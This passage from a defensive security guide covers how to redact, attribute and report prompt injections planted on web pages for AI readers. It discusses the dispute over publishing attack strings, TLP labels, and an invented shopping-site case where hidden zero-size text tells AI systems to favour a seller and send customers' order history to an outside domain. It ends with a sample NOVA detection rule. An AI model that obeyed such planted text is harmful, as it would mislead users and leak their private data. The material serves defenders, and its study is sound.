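Shah found that telling models not to carry out fixes can sharply reduce compliance. But that instruction was in the operator's prompt to the agent, whereas Unit 42's warning is in the material the agent reads. Analysts can get closer to Shah's conditions by putting a similar instruction in their own request.

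A system that retrieves only selected passages, like the chatbot in the gerbil example, could also pick up a quoted lure without the warning at the top of the page. A short label next to every quotation is safer.

Delimiters mark where untrusted text begins and ends. Botsters offers AI agents a feed of its forum that uses delimiters to mark what users wrote and includes information about how far to trust each post. Unlike a general warning, delimiters stay with the text, and ordinary software can use them to remove the text before a model reads it.

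But a model may not follow the markers. Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage influenced a model more than the tag around it. An attacker who knows the closing marker can also put a copy of it in a post, so that the rest of the post appears to be outside the untrusted section. A publisher can prevent this by deleting any copies of the markers from the quoted text, or by using a new random marker for each document.

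### The dispute over publishing attack strings

These techniques mainly protect AI systems that read a report. Security specialists disagree about whether writers should also withhold attack strings (the exact texts used in attacks) from human attackers.

In November 2025 Disesdi Cox, who writes a newsletter on AI security, criticised AI red teams for putting libraries of attack prompts online. Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, replied the same day and quoted many of Cox's main claims. (OPSEC, or operational security, means keeping useful information from an adversary.) In the quoted passages, Cox argues that these attacks have no fix, because a developer who blocks 50,000 prompts still leaves nearly infinite variations, and an attacker can alter a published prompt until a version gets through. Cox concludes that a red team that publishes its test prompts endangers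 every client it has had.

Miessler interprets this as a claim that attack strings are like zero-days, flaws that attackers can use before a fix exists and that researchers usually don't publish immediately. He thinks the strings are more like Metasploit, a public toolkit of ready-made attacks that defenders also use for testing. He argues that defenders need to know how attacks work, and that a defence that removes 50% to 90% of the risk is still worth having. He also thinks that serious attackers already know how to generate variations automatically.

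Good evidence supports Cox's claim that attackers can reuse a working string. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026) reports on a public competition to attack AI agents. The researchers tried successful entries on other models, and the types that transferred best worked about 30% of the time. One group of 63 nearly identical entries worked across nine models and produced 21 of the competition's 41 target behaviours. But the researchers note that the entrants may have written similar texts because they already knew the same techniques, which supports Miessler's point about what attackers know.

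Miessler's evidence that defenders gain more is weaker. He gives no source for the 50% to 90% figure, and his claim that sharing favours defenders rests on research by his own AI system, whose results he calls mixed. The web survey better supports publishing common wordings, because a few dozen templates account for nearly all the injections it found, and developers can test their systems against those templates. LogJack suggests this benefit is limited, because filters that recognised an instruction by itself missed it inside a log.

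The comparison with zero-days holds only for some attacks. Researchers delay publishing a zero-day so that the software's maker can fix it first. If a string exploits a general weakness of language models, a fix may never arrive, so the delay could last indefinitely. But an attack on a particular product often depends on something its maker can change. For example, Anthropic could not make its coding agent immune to injection, but it did close the gap that exposed an API key.

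*AI Red Teaming Has A Subspace Solution* (Cox, 2026) describes a way to find attacks on a system by practising on substitute models. Cox acknowledges that attackers can use the method too, but she does not object to publishing attack methods in general, and writes that she published this one because AI security companies had ignored her warnings. If the method works as well as she believes, skilled attackers have little need for other people's prompts, and publishing a prompt mainly helps less skilled ones.

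In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who leads the company's simulated attacks on clients, argues that public research can become training data for AI models, which then help less experienced attackers turn a known technique into a working attack. He expects researchers to share more of their newest work in private groups, although this would make it harder for newcomers to learn and for security companies to build detections. If he is right, a structural description gives less protection than it once did, because a model can help someone turn it back into an attack.

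Botsters favours openness and argues that closed security is fragile. It lets anyone test a text against its scanner. Developers can use this to find gaps, but attackers can keep rewording a text until the scanner misses it, much as Cox describes.

Cox and Miessler agree on more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Miessler says the testers he knows keep prompts that worked on customers out of anything they release. Their real disagreement is about general collections, so a sensible rule depends on the kind of text:

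- A generic wording that already appears on hundreds of sites gives attackers almost nothing new. The main reason to change it is to protect AI readers.
- A string that worked on a named system tells attackers what to send and where to send it. The operator should receive it first, and the public should get only its structure until the operator has fixed the problem.
- For a new technique that is not tied to one product, a writer can describe how it works and give the exact strings only to people who build or test defences.

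Any delay in publishing needs an end date, because some companies will not act. When Shah reported that his instructions got past Google's filter, Google replied that its reward programme did not cover such bypasses, however serious.

### Releasing different versions to different people

A writer can publish some details of an attempt and restrict others. Security teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that show how far a recipient may pass information on. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, adopted the current version, 2.0, in November 2022, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage*.

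The first two columns below summarise FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*. The third is a recommendation for injection reports.

| Label | Who may receive the information | What to include |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only | Private conversations; a string that still works on a named system |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The stored page and system details, for the affected company |
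| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus clients who need to know | The address of a page that is still live |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community, but not through public channels | Exact text that no longer works on a named system, with addresses replaced; detection rules |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Structure, carrier, dates, results and the attacker's defanged addresses |

FIRST reserves TLP:CLEAR for information with minimal or no foreseeable risk of misuse. A widely copied joke about random numbers probably qualifies, but a string that recently made a shopping assistant leak data does not. TLP:GREEN is also a poor choice for such a string because, unless the sender defines the community, it allows sharing with everyone who works in cybersecurity or defence.

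Writing a separate document for each audience is best. If one document contains both a harmless description and a dangerous string, the whole document has to carry the label the string requires, and people who could have used the description may never receive it.

The labels depend on recipients' cooperation, since the protocol can't prevent anyone from forwarding a message. FIRST also says it did not design TLP to set rules for handling information. The protocol doesn't address whether a recipient may paste restricted text into an AI assistant run by another company. Doing so could disclose the text and expose the assistant to the injection. A sender can explicitly forbid this, because FIRST lets senders add restrictions that recipients must follow. Programs that exchange reports automatically need their own way of applying the labels, because FIRST leaves that to their designers.

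### Personal data and notice to site owners

A log entry may contain a customer's conversation, a job applicant's résumé or an email from someone who had nothing to do with the attack. Readers rarely need the names, so a writer can replace them with consistent labels, such as "Customer 1", that keep the sequence of events clear. The writer should remove passwords and access keys entirely. Grimminck advises against sharing credentials even in defanged form.

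Personal data can also be in less obvious places, such as a session cookie in a saved server response or the logged-in user's name in a screenshot. Covering a name with a black box in a PDF can leave the text underneath, where software can extract it just as it extracts a hidden injection. The collector should redact a copy, calculate a new hash for it, and leave the original untouched.

Naming a website can amount to accusing its owner. Unit 42 identifies the personal site whose copyright notice it rated as critical, and its screenshot shows the owner's name. A reader who sees only the rating could easily take this person for a serious attacker. Leaving out the domain, as Khodayari and colleagues did in their public dataset, may not protect an owner, because someone can find the site by searching for the text if it is unusual and appears on only one site.

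Whoever found the lure should usually tell the site's owner before publishing, especially if a commenter, seller or intruder could have planted it. The owner can remove the text and may have records of who added it. The finder should save the evidence before contacting the owner, who may delete the page immediately. If the owner seems to be the attacker, telling them would mostly serve as a warning, so it makes more sense to contact the site's hosting company.

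There is no agreed waiting period before publication. A page's owner should be able to remove a line within a few days, but the operator of an affected AI system may need weeks to change what its agent can do. If other agents are likely to visit the page in the meantime, their operators have a good reason to learn its address early, even if the public does not.

### A redacted version of the shop.example entry

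The table shows how the operator of the invented shopping assistant could prepare its log entry for publication while the hidden passage is still on shop.example. Suppose the passage tells AI systems to send the customer's order history to collect.example, a domain the attacker controls.

| Field | Public version | What a defender loses |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A product comparison page on a shopping site | The ability to block the page or check logs for visits to it |
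| Dates | First seen 3 November 2026; still present 5 November | The exact time, which could help match the event with other logs |
| How found | A user complained about a recommendation | Almost nothing |
| Injected text | [address to AI systems] [order to favour one seller] [order to send order history to an outside address] | The ability to replay the lure or search for copies of it |
| Outside address | `collect[.]example` | Nothing, if their software can restore the address |
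| Carrier and visibility | Page element below a product; font size 0 | Almost nothing |
| Provenance | Unknown; sellers can edit their own descriptions | Nothing |
| Seller | Not named | The ability to check the same seller's pages on other sites |
| Stored copy | Withheld | The means to verify the other fields |
| AI system | A shopping assistant; product and version withheld | Its customers can't tell that they may be affected |
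| User's request and system prompt | Request for a product recommendation; prompt withheld | The ability to repeat the test exactly |
| Tools and data | Could read order history and open any web address | Nothing |
| Outcome | Recommended the favoured seller; sent no order records; unknown whether it tried | Nothing |
| Replay | Recommended that seller in 17 of 20 runs with the passage and 6 of 20 without it | Nothing |

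Defenders lose the most when the injected text is left out. A developer who reads this version knows to look for tiny text with two requests, but can't test whether a particular filter would catch it. Once the exact text no longer works on the assistant, the operator can share it with other security teams, with a reserved domain in place of collect.example. This replacement should make little difference to a replay. All the commands in LogJack also point to reserved domains.

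The attacker's address is worth publishing because it is the easiest detail to search for. Another company that finds a request to collect.example in its network logs will know which agent to examine, even if the injection was worded differently. Before publishing the address, the operator should check that the domain doesn't belong to an innocent company or a shared service. The public version keeps the address and the injected request in separate fields, so that no single field gives an AI reader a complete instruction.

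Seller A benefits from the passage, but the operator has no evidence that Seller A wrote it. A competitor could have planted it to get Seller A banned. Withholding the name avoids a possibly false accusation, and shop.example can investigate privately using its record of who edited the page.

Removing some details makes it safer to publish others. Defenders benefit from knowing about the combination of private data and unrestricted web access, because it explains why the second request is dangerous. Publishing the product's name as well would show attackers which assistant to target. Leaving it out makes the description much less useful to them, although someone who knows the market may still guess the product.

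Withholding the page's address is the hardest omission to justify, because other companies' assistants may read the passage while it stays up. The operator should tell shop.example immediately and give the address to other assistant providers under TLP:AMBER. If the shop does nothing for a week, it is probably better to publish the defanged address.

Suppose instead that shop.example removes the passage on 14 November, and a week later the operator limits the web addresses its assistant can open. The operator can then publish a second version that names both the site and the assistant. Customers who bought a kettle on the assistant's advice in early November could learn from it that a hidden passage may have influenced the recommendation.

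## What can be said about who was behind an attempt?

Attribution is a judgement about which person or group is responsible for an attempt. For most lures on the web, the evidence shows roughly how the text got onto the page but not who wrote it. Reports often merge four separate questions:

- Who wrote the wording?
- Who placed it on the page?
- Who controls the site?
- Who would benefit if an AI system complied?

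On a personal website, one person may be the answer to all four questions. On a job board, an employer may copy a line from a forum into an advertisement on a site that somebody else runs. With the links behind "summarise with AI" buttons that Microsoft studied, the maker of a free software package may have written the wording, and a marketing agency may have installed the package on a client's site.

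Even the beneficiary can be hard to identify. One request Microsoft found promoted a domain easily confused with a well-known website, so a hurried analyst could blame the wrong company.

### Who placed the text

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections they found in Common Crawl by apparent source. The host percentages follow from their counts.

| Apparent source | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
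|---|---|---|---|
| Site operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 (63%) |
| Contributor, such as an employer advertising a job | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 (9%) |
| Commenter | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 (28%) |

Commenters account for very few injections but more than a quarter of the affected hosts. Contributors and commenters together account for 106 of the 285 hosts, so always blaming the site's operator would be wrong for more than a third of them, even if the researchers sorted every case correctly.

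The sorting depends mainly on where the text appears. More than half of the injections in the operator category are in HTTP headers, which visitors normally can't change, but a hosting company, a plug-in or an intruder may be able to. "Site operator" is therefore a good first guess about who placed a text, but it doesn't show who wrote it.

### Why a listed domain does not identify a culprit

Unit 42 ends its article on web injections with a list of 16 websites and pages. One is the scam advertisement aimed at an AI reviewer. Others are a spa's website, several personal sites and an article about accessibility settings with a hidden instruction to print "cabbage" five million times. In the list's heading, Unit 42 accurately describes these only as sites containing injections. But in the article's summary it attributes the attacks to "malicious websites", even though its own lowest severity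 level covers playful and protective texts.

Unit 42's list becomes less accurate when others copy it. OffSeq's *Web-Based Indirect Prompt Injection Observed in the Wild*, an entry on a threat-intelligence site, includes the accessibility article's whole domain as well as the page's address. A company that imports the entry could block the whole site because of one joke. The entry also includes the scam site's name without its first letter, a domain that isn't in Unit 42's list and could belong to nobody or to an innocent business.

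Some indicators also involve companies that only provide a service and had no part in writing the injections. Unit 42's list includes subdomains that customers of a hosting service can create, and three payment links at Stripe and PayPal. The payment links are still useful because Stripe and PayPal can look up the account holders.

Sewani lists all ten domains in Forcepoint's article as indicators, and Forcepoint blocks the addresses for its customers. One domain belongs to the site with a hidden request that AI systems credit its author. A security company may have good reason to block such a page, but blocking it requires much less evidence than accusing its owner.

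### What shared wording can show

Sewani argues that shared templates on several domains suggest "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse, but they write that their data show only that the practice is becoming routine, not that it is coordinated. Google attributes most of the malicious texts it found to individual website authors running experiments or pranks. It doesn't discuss shared templates, so its findings don't directly contradict Sewani's.

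Shared wording can also have other explanations. People may have copied the text from one another or used the same software, one operator may run many sites, or two people could have got similar text from the same chatbot.

Microsoft's cases are the best evidence for shared software, because Microsoft traced the similar requests on different companies' sites to publicly available tools. The tooling was organised in that sense, but Microsoft does not report that the companies worked together. Sewani could therefore be right about the tools even if there was no organised group of attackers.

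Sewani also concludes from a hidden text on a single listed domain that several actors share a template or toolkit, and that the text may be a test for vulnerable AI systems. If several actors were sharing it, there would be copies on sites with different operators, but the article lists only one domain for this text. A test is useful only if its author can see the results, so an analyst should check whether the text makes an AI system contact an outside address.

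Another of Sewani's cases is an HTML comment labelled "AI funnies". Sewani thinks the label was designed to look like a developer's note in case somebody inspected the code. A simpler explanation is that a developer wrote it to label a joke.

Some of the similarity also comes from Forcepoint's search for known phrases, which many of its finds were bound to share. What matters is how much likelier a match is if the sites have the same operator than if they don't:

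odds after the match = odds before × (chance of a match with one operator / chance with separate operators)

A rare detail shared by two sites is better evidence that they have the same operator than a common phrase is. As an invented example, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that two sites have the same operator, which is odds of 1 to 9. If both sites contain the same popular joke, and the chance of that is 90% with one operator and 30% with separate operators, the odds rise to 3 to 9, or 25%. If the sites instead share a payment account, and the chance of that is 90% with one operator but only 0.1% with separate operators, the odds rise to 100 to 1, or about 99%.

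Unit 42 and Forcepoint both found the $5,000 request. Unit 42 found it on two domains with similar names, and the PayPal account has the same name as one of them. This strongly suggests that one operator runs both sites, but it doesn't identify the operator or show whether the request is serious.

### The template on a thousand hosts

Trend Micro's *Threat Attribution Framework* describes how the security company challenges its own conclusions through analysis of competing hypotheses. In this method, an analyst lists the possible explanations, compares each piece of evidence with all of them, and looks for evidence that an explanation can't account for. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well doesn't help the analyst choose between them.

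The table applies the method to a test case, the fixed-phrase template that Khodayari and colleagues found on about a thousand hosts, probably in the X-LLM header.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People copied the text | Small differences in wording, different header names, gradual spread | Identical text in the same header everywhere |
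| Software adds it by default | The same program on hosts with unrelated owners | Many hosts that have the text but not the program |
| One operator runs the hosts | Shared certificates, networks or registration details | Clearly unrelated owners |
| Several groups coordinate | Unrelated owners and software, but changes at the same time | Changes at unrelated times |

If the template is the text in the X-LLM header, nearly every host using that header sends the same wording. The more common X-AI header appears 6,535 times, but no template appears more than 3,504 times, so X-AI must contain at least two templates. People who adopt a header name on their own seem to choose their own text. Uniform wording in X-LLM would therefore make a thousand separate acts of copying less likely, and favour shared software or a single operator.

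The template appears on almost exactly one page per host, but this is mostly a result of how the researchers found the hosts, so it is weak evidence of automatic installation. Most of the hosts came from Censys and Shodan, and the confirmed results from Censys average only about 1.1 pages per host across all templates.

The published counts don't show whether the cause is software or one operator. A researcher could search Censys for the header and compare the hosts' certificates, software and networks. Khodayari and colleagues also offer their full dataset, including the domains, to researchers whose applications they approve.

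Khodayari and colleagues describe texts that protect personal information as spread broadly across many sites, and count 1,501 hosts that carry them. Only 1,024 hosts in the collection lack the fixed-phrase template, so at least 477 of the 1,501 have it. If one operator runs those hosts, far fewer people are using injections to protect personal information than the host count suggests.

Accounts can be just as misleading as hosts. In *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Keane (2026) classified 13,799 of 137,014 items from the agent network Moltbook as injections. The rate was higher in an earlier, smaller collection, and Keane attributes the difference to a single account's activity. The account doesn't identify who was behind the posts, because an AI agent may have written them without its owner asking.

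### How a guess becomes data

Turning a cautious sentence into a database entry can remove its caution. For example, dogesec's conversion of PromptIntel records would list "anonymous researcher" as a threat actor. The phrase may refer to someone who wrote the prompt for a study, and it certainly doesn't name a group of attackers.

The conversion creates a STIX threat-actor object, of type "unknown", for any text in a record's actor field. For this record, it would link that object to the detection rule, which it also links to the prompt and six malware files. A person looking at the diagram would see an apparent attacker connected, through the rule, to malware. If other contributors use the same phrase in the actor field, a platform that merges actors by name could combine several unrelated people into one prolific attacker.

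dogesec presents the conversion as a minimal proof of concept, and it uses the vague relationship "related-to", which doesn't mean that the actor wrote the prompt. A safer conversion would create a threat-actor object only when an analyst has identified a group and given a reason. It would put any other text from the field in a note.

OffSeq's entry on the Forcepoint article similarly distorts Sewani's remark about organised tooling. Its machine-written summary turns "shared injection templates" into "coordinated use" of them and calls the ten finds a "campaign". OffSeq's system produced the summary about 15 minutes after adding the entry. The entry's adversary field is still empty, which more accurately reflects what is known.

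Leaving out the actor field prevents this error, but it can remove useful information. The fields that Botsters lists for its Observatory don't include the account that posted an attempt, so a reader can't tell whether 50 attempts came from 50 accounts or one. Recording a consistent label for each account, such as "Account 12", would show this without suggesting who was behind the account.

Claims that name a well-known group need even more care. Forcepoint's *Invisible Prompts Turn AI Summaries into Attack Vectors* reports that threat intelligence indicates the hacking groups APT28 and Lazarus are testing hidden prompts. Western governments link APT28 to Russia and Lazarus to North Korea. A record that repeats such a claim should include its source, the samples behind it and the stated level of confidence. If these aren't available, the record should attribute the claim to its publisher,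 in this case Forcepoint, and not present it as a finding.

### How threat analysts attribute attacks

Security companies can group related attacks before they know who is responsible. In a 2025 framework, Unit 42 distinguishes activity clusters, temporary groups and formally named threat actors. A cluster is a set of events that seem related. Its label can include "UNK" to show that something about it, such as the motive, is unknown.

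In Unit 42's naming example, researchers found that two clusters shared phishing and control servers and malware, some of it custom-made. They then tracked the clusters together as a temporary group, which could get a formal name only after more evidence accumulated over time. A joke that appears on two websites is hardly enough evidence to put them in the same cluster.

The framework covers attackers' methods, tools, precautions, networks, victims and timing, according to a case study by Unit 42. It scores each piece of evidence with the Admiralty System, which grades the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of its information. Wilhoit and Falcone's *From clusters to actors* gives internal telemetry and public reports as examples of sources to grade. A company's telemetry may be a very reliable source on whether a page contained an injection, but the conclusion that a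 criminal group put it there could still be weak.

Trend Micro organises its evidence with the Diamond Model, which connects an adversary, their capabilities, their infrastructure and their victims. An injection found on the web typically fills in little of this model. The text shows something about the author's capabilities, and the domain may be part of their infrastructure, but there is often no known victim, and the analyst is still trying to identify the adversary. The framework also involves separating high-value evidence from disposable indicators, and most injection wording is disposable because anyone can copy or change it.

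Shared techniques also make ordinary cyberattacks hard to attribute. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025) cite interviews in which threat analysts often called attackers' techniques generic and inconsistent. Their study therefore looked for behaviours, or combinations of behaviours, that only one group uses. The same approach could work for injections, because a header name, a hiding method and an outside address might each be common but rarely appear together. However, a combination that is unique in a small collection may be common elsewhere.

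Saha and colleagues also note that groups may acquire other people's tools to make attribution harder. Deliberately leaving evidence that points to someone else, called a false flag, is very easy with prompt injections. An attacker can copy another person's text exactly, write in another language or ask an AI system to promote a rival. The scam page's use of several languages therefore doesn't indicate where its author came from.

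There is no agreed confidence scale for injection reports. We recommend the following definitions, applied separately to each of the four questions.

| Confidence | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| High | Several independent kinds of evidence, including some that are hard to fake, such as a site's editing records; the analyst has checked the main alternatives and found evidence against them |
| Moderate | Good evidence of one kind, such as a shared payment account, but at least one plausible alternative remains |
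| Low | Mainly wording, language or apparent benefit |
| Unknown | Nothing that favours one answer over another |

A confidence level describes the quality of the evidence, while words such as "probably" describe how likely a conclusion is. A report may need both, as in "One operator probably runs both sites. Our confidence is moderate because we have not seen the account records."

### The harms and uses of attribution

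A mistaken attribution can damage an innocent person's reputation or business. Khodayari and colleagues left domains out of their public dataset partly to protect site owners' reputations. The danger is greatest for small sites, whose owners may not know that their domain is on a threat list or how to get it removed.

Mistakes also lead to the wrong response. If a commenter planted the text, the site's owner can delete the comment and close the account. If an intruder planted it, the owner is a victim and needs to find out what else the intruder changed. An investigator who mistakes the owner for the attacker may not warn them, so the intruder could keep access longer. Wrongly blaming a government can have more serious consequences. The real attacker also benefits if investigators stop looking.

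Attribution is still worth attempting despite these risks, because it can help in ways that filtering a text cannot. For example, Zscaler followed one GitHub account to repositories tied to similar sites. A hosting company or payment provider can close accounts that belong to the same operation, and investigators can warn people who used its other sites. Courts also need to know who was responsible. The Brazilian court could fine the two lawyers behind a hidden instruction because it knew whose petition contained it.

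Many of these responses don't require a person's name. An investigator needs to know who controls the page to remove a lure, and a payment provider needs to know the account to stop payments. Prosecution requires much stronger evidence that a particular person placed the text or had someone else place it. It therefore makes sense to keep account details and editing records even when they don't yet identify anyone, and to give them to the organisations that can follow them up.

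### Wording for an unknown author

The invented shop.example case shows how an entry can be useful without naming an attacker. The operator of the shopping assistant could write the following in its private log:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the wording? | Unknown. We have found no other copies. |
| Who placed it? | Unknown. Sellers can edit their own descriptions on this page. We have asked shop.example for its editing records. |
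| Who controls the site? | The operator of shop.example (high confidence). We have no evidence that it knew about the passage. |
| Who would benefit? | Seller A from the recommendation, and whoever controls collect.example from the order history (moderate confidence). This does not show that either of them placed the text. |
| Which explanations remain? | Seller A or its agency; a competitor trying to get Seller A banned; a data thief using Seller A's name as cover; an intruder. |
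| What could settle it? | The editing records, and account details for collect.example. |
| Threat actor | None identified. Do not create a threat-actor object. |

The public version needs only two sentences: "We do not know who wrote or placed this text. It was on a page that several sellers can edit, and the seller it favours may not be responsible."

If the editing records later show that the change came from Seller A's account, the new entry should be "Someone using Seller A's account added the passage". Investigators should write "Seller A added the passage" only after they have ruled out a stolen password.

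## Where do reports go, and what can defenders do with them?

No single organisation collects reports of prompt injections found in the field, so the finder has to work out who can act on each one. A website's owner can delete the injected text, and the operator of an AI system that might follow it can restrict the system's agent, but neither can do the other's part. Other defenders can search their own records for the same text.

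### Site owners and AI vendors

If a malicious prompt is still live on a web page, the best first contact is usually the page's owner or hosting company, because deleting the text protects every AI system that visits the page. An AI vendor needs a report when its product appears to follow the text in a log or replay.

Gavish describes how Google handles new attacks on its Workspace products. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is already in Google's catalogue, label its technique and impact, and assign it to the people responsible. The attacks come from Google's own testers, outside researchers it rewards, and public posts. A published report can therefore reach the catalogue even if its author never contacts the company.

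Official reporting channels are often narrow in what they accept or ask for. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Google's reward programme defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts reports on only three. Most forms ask for the model's name but not its version or how the user accessed it, although developers said they need those details. People reporting an attack can include them anyway, along with the agent's tools and the input it received.

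The researchers found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same weakness, so anyone who finds a lure that affects several assistants will probably have to contact each developer separately.

A software flaw that an injection exploits, such as the one that let Claude Code Action read an API key, needs a separate report, because the software's maker can fix it even if no one has planted an injection to exploit it. If the flaw affects several companies, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University can coordinate the fixes, though it can do little about an injection hidden on a shop's website.

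### Shared collections, databases and exchanges

PromptIntel collects adversarial prompts and distributes them with detection rules. *CTI Session*, an announcement of a talk by Roccia, describes it as a place to submit, verify and share prompts, but doesn't explain who verifies them. Filigran still listed an OpenCTI connector for PromptIntel in late November 2026. The connector calculates a score for each imported prompt from the prompt's severity and users' ratings. If the prompt has a detection rule, the connector also creates a STIX sighting. A sighting normally means that somebody has seen the prompt in use, but analysts should check that this happened before counting it as a field observation.

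The Botsters Observatory is more open, because anyone can download its records or suggest new patterns, but users who need verified attacks still have to review the entries.

The AI Incident Database accepts public submissions, which its editors check and anyone can read, but it is mainly for cases of harm.

MITRE's incident-sharing scheme is more private. According to MITRE, anyone can submit an incident, but only trusted contributors receive the anonymised data. SecurityWeek reports that MITRE considers organisations for that group after they submit an incident. This rewards companies for contributing, although an independent researcher could submit a report and never see what others had found. MITRE wanted the submission form to have few required fields, but Longpre and colleagues counted 53 fields, 15 of them required. Sundar (2025) announced a programme to build on the scheme and identify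 new AI security incidents.

In the United States, CISA and its industry partnership, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. It is a guide to voluntary information sharing, not a collection that defenders can search. CISA also has an incident form, which has 18 to 20 required fields and is mainly for attacks on government and critical infrastructure.

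A newer US exchange, Gold Eagle, handles software vulnerabilities that AI models discover. Gold (2026) reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that the White House set it up to keep companies and agencies from duplicating work on the same flaws. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, participation is voluntary, and Gold Eagle discloses flaws through VINCE, a coordination platform run by the institute that houses CERT/CC. Neither account mentions text planted to manipulate AI systems, so malicious instructions on a web page appear to fall outside Gold Eagle's scope.

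CISA helps manage Gold Eagle but is not on the White House's AI task force. Experts said its absence could hamper the task force's work with operators of critical infrastructure (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). An operator with an urgent case should therefore not assume that one federal body will pass its report to the others.

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues built, is meant to reduce this duplication. A reporter fills in at least six fields, downloads a machine-readable report and can send it to several developers, databases and coordinators at once. By default, FLARE-AI doesn't store the report. Its routing works best when the reporter can name the affected AI system, because it then adds the model's developer to the recipients automatically. Someone who has found only a hidden line of text on a web page has no model to name, and the listed recipients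 don't include the site's owner.

The table compares the channels. The last column gives dated evidence of whether each channel is active, because a form can stay online even if nobody reads the submissions.

| Channel | Who can submit | Who verifies | Who can read | Latest evidence of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptIntel | Its community | Unclear; users rate entries | People with an access key, and OpenCTI users | Connector listed in late November 2026 |
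| Botsters Observatory | Forum users, through their posts; anyone can suggest patterns | Two automatic checks | Anyone | Project description is undated |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Editors | Anyone | New editorial guide in 2026 |
| MITRE incident sharing | Anyone | Not stated | Trusted contributors | Form online in July 2025 |
| CERT/CC | Anyone with a software flaw to report | Coordinators and vendors | Affected vendors, then usually the public | Gold Eagle uses VINCE in 2026 |
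| CISA incident form | Affected organisations | CISA | CISA and those it shares with | Form online in July 2025 |
| Gold Eagle | Participating companies and agencies | Government and industry engineers | Vendors, operators and agencies | Launched in July 2026 |
| FLARE-AI | Anyone | Each recipient | Recipients the reporter chooses | Released in summer 2026 |

For most lures, it is reasonable to report first to the site's owner, then to the operator of any AI system if there is evidence that it followed the lure's instructions, and then to a collection that other defenders can search. This order is a recommendation, since no standard sets one.

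### What carries over from a proposal on jailbreaks

People who discover jailbreaks have similar trouble reporting them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, blame missing reporting channels, broad non-disclosure agreements and private grading criteria. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI, now SpaceXAI, a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

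They ask developers to take four steps now. NDAs should let researchers describe their work after a fix or a reasonable delay, and let them tell governments and other affected developers before then. Developers should also publish their criteria for severity, accept reports all year and regularly share jailbreak data with one another. Later, an independent clearinghouse would grade reports, notify every affected developer at once, set a limited embargo, pay researchers and publish statistics on how long fixes take.

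Barton-Cooper and Gleave are writing about attacks that researchers create. For injections found in the field, parts of the proposal need changing:

| Part of the proposal | Use for an injection found in the field |
|---|---|
| One report that reaches everyone affected | Very useful, but recipients should include site owners, hosting companies and agent operators |
| Public severity criteria | Useful if they take account of the agent's tools and data |
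| Channels open all year | Useful without changes |
| Statistics on time to fix | Useful if they separate deleting the page from fixing the AI system |
| Narrower NDAs | Relevant only if the finder reports through a programme that requires one |
| Embargo | Useful for details such as the affected assistant's name, but often harmful for the page's address |
| Identity checks on submitters | Excessive for someone who has noticed a hidden line |
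| Bounties | Risky if they reward the number of lures found |

The most important difference between reporting a jailbreak and reporting a lure is the value of an embargo. A researcher who finds a jailbreak may be the only person who knows it, so keeping it secret gives the developer time to respond. The attacker who planted a lure already has the text, so withholding its address from other operators mainly leaves their agents exposed.

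Bounties could also encourage people to plant a lure on a website and then claim a reward for finding it. Jailbreak bounties don't have this problem because they pay people to make the jailbreak. Paying for evidence about a flaw in a particular AI system would reduce the incentive to plant lures.

### Why exact matching fails

A defender who receives the text of an injection can search for it, but an exact search misses almost any rewording, so dogesec replaced its exact patterns with NOVA rules. Filigran's connector still creates exact patterns as well.

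Exact matching is still worthwhile for a web address or a widely copied template. It is fast, and analysts can easily see why a text matched. To match attacks that are worded differently, a defender needs to compare meanings.

Software can do this with the kind of number lists that Khodayari and colleagues used to group texts, which are called embeddings. One common way to compare two embeddings, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

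similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. The bottom line adjusts for how large the numbers in each list are overall. Two passages with the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same. A value near 1 suggests that the passages share a similar subject or request, but it can't show whether the author is giving an instruction or quoting one.

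McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, recommends labelling attacks by the attacker's goal. For example, requests to "show current customer info" and "pull the active account record" share few words but have the same aim. McHugh suggests recording the tool an attacker wants to use separately from the phrases used to request it. Defenders can then find related attempts even when the texts have no words in common.

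### A NOVA rule and its false alarms

Nova Hunting, the project behind Roccia's detection tool NOVA, keeps a public repository of rules. A rule can combine keywords, similarity of meaning and a model's judgement. The tool's maintainer, fr0gger, warns in *NOVA* that the tool is in beta and may have bugs.

The following untested rule uses the published format. It looks for text like the hidden passage on the invented shop.example page.

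```
rule FavourOneSeller
{
    meta:
        description = "Text telling an AI which seller to favour"
        author = "Example"

    keywords:
        $reader = /\b(AI|assistant|language model)s?\b/i
        $choice = /\b(recommend|prefer|favou?r)/i

    semantics:
        $meaning = "a request for AI systems to favour a seller" (0.6)

    llm:
        $judge = "Is this text an instruction to an AI to favour
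                  a seller, and not a quotation or discussion?" (0.7)

    condition:
        keywords.$reader and keywords.$choice and
        (semantics.$meaning or llm.$judge)
}
```

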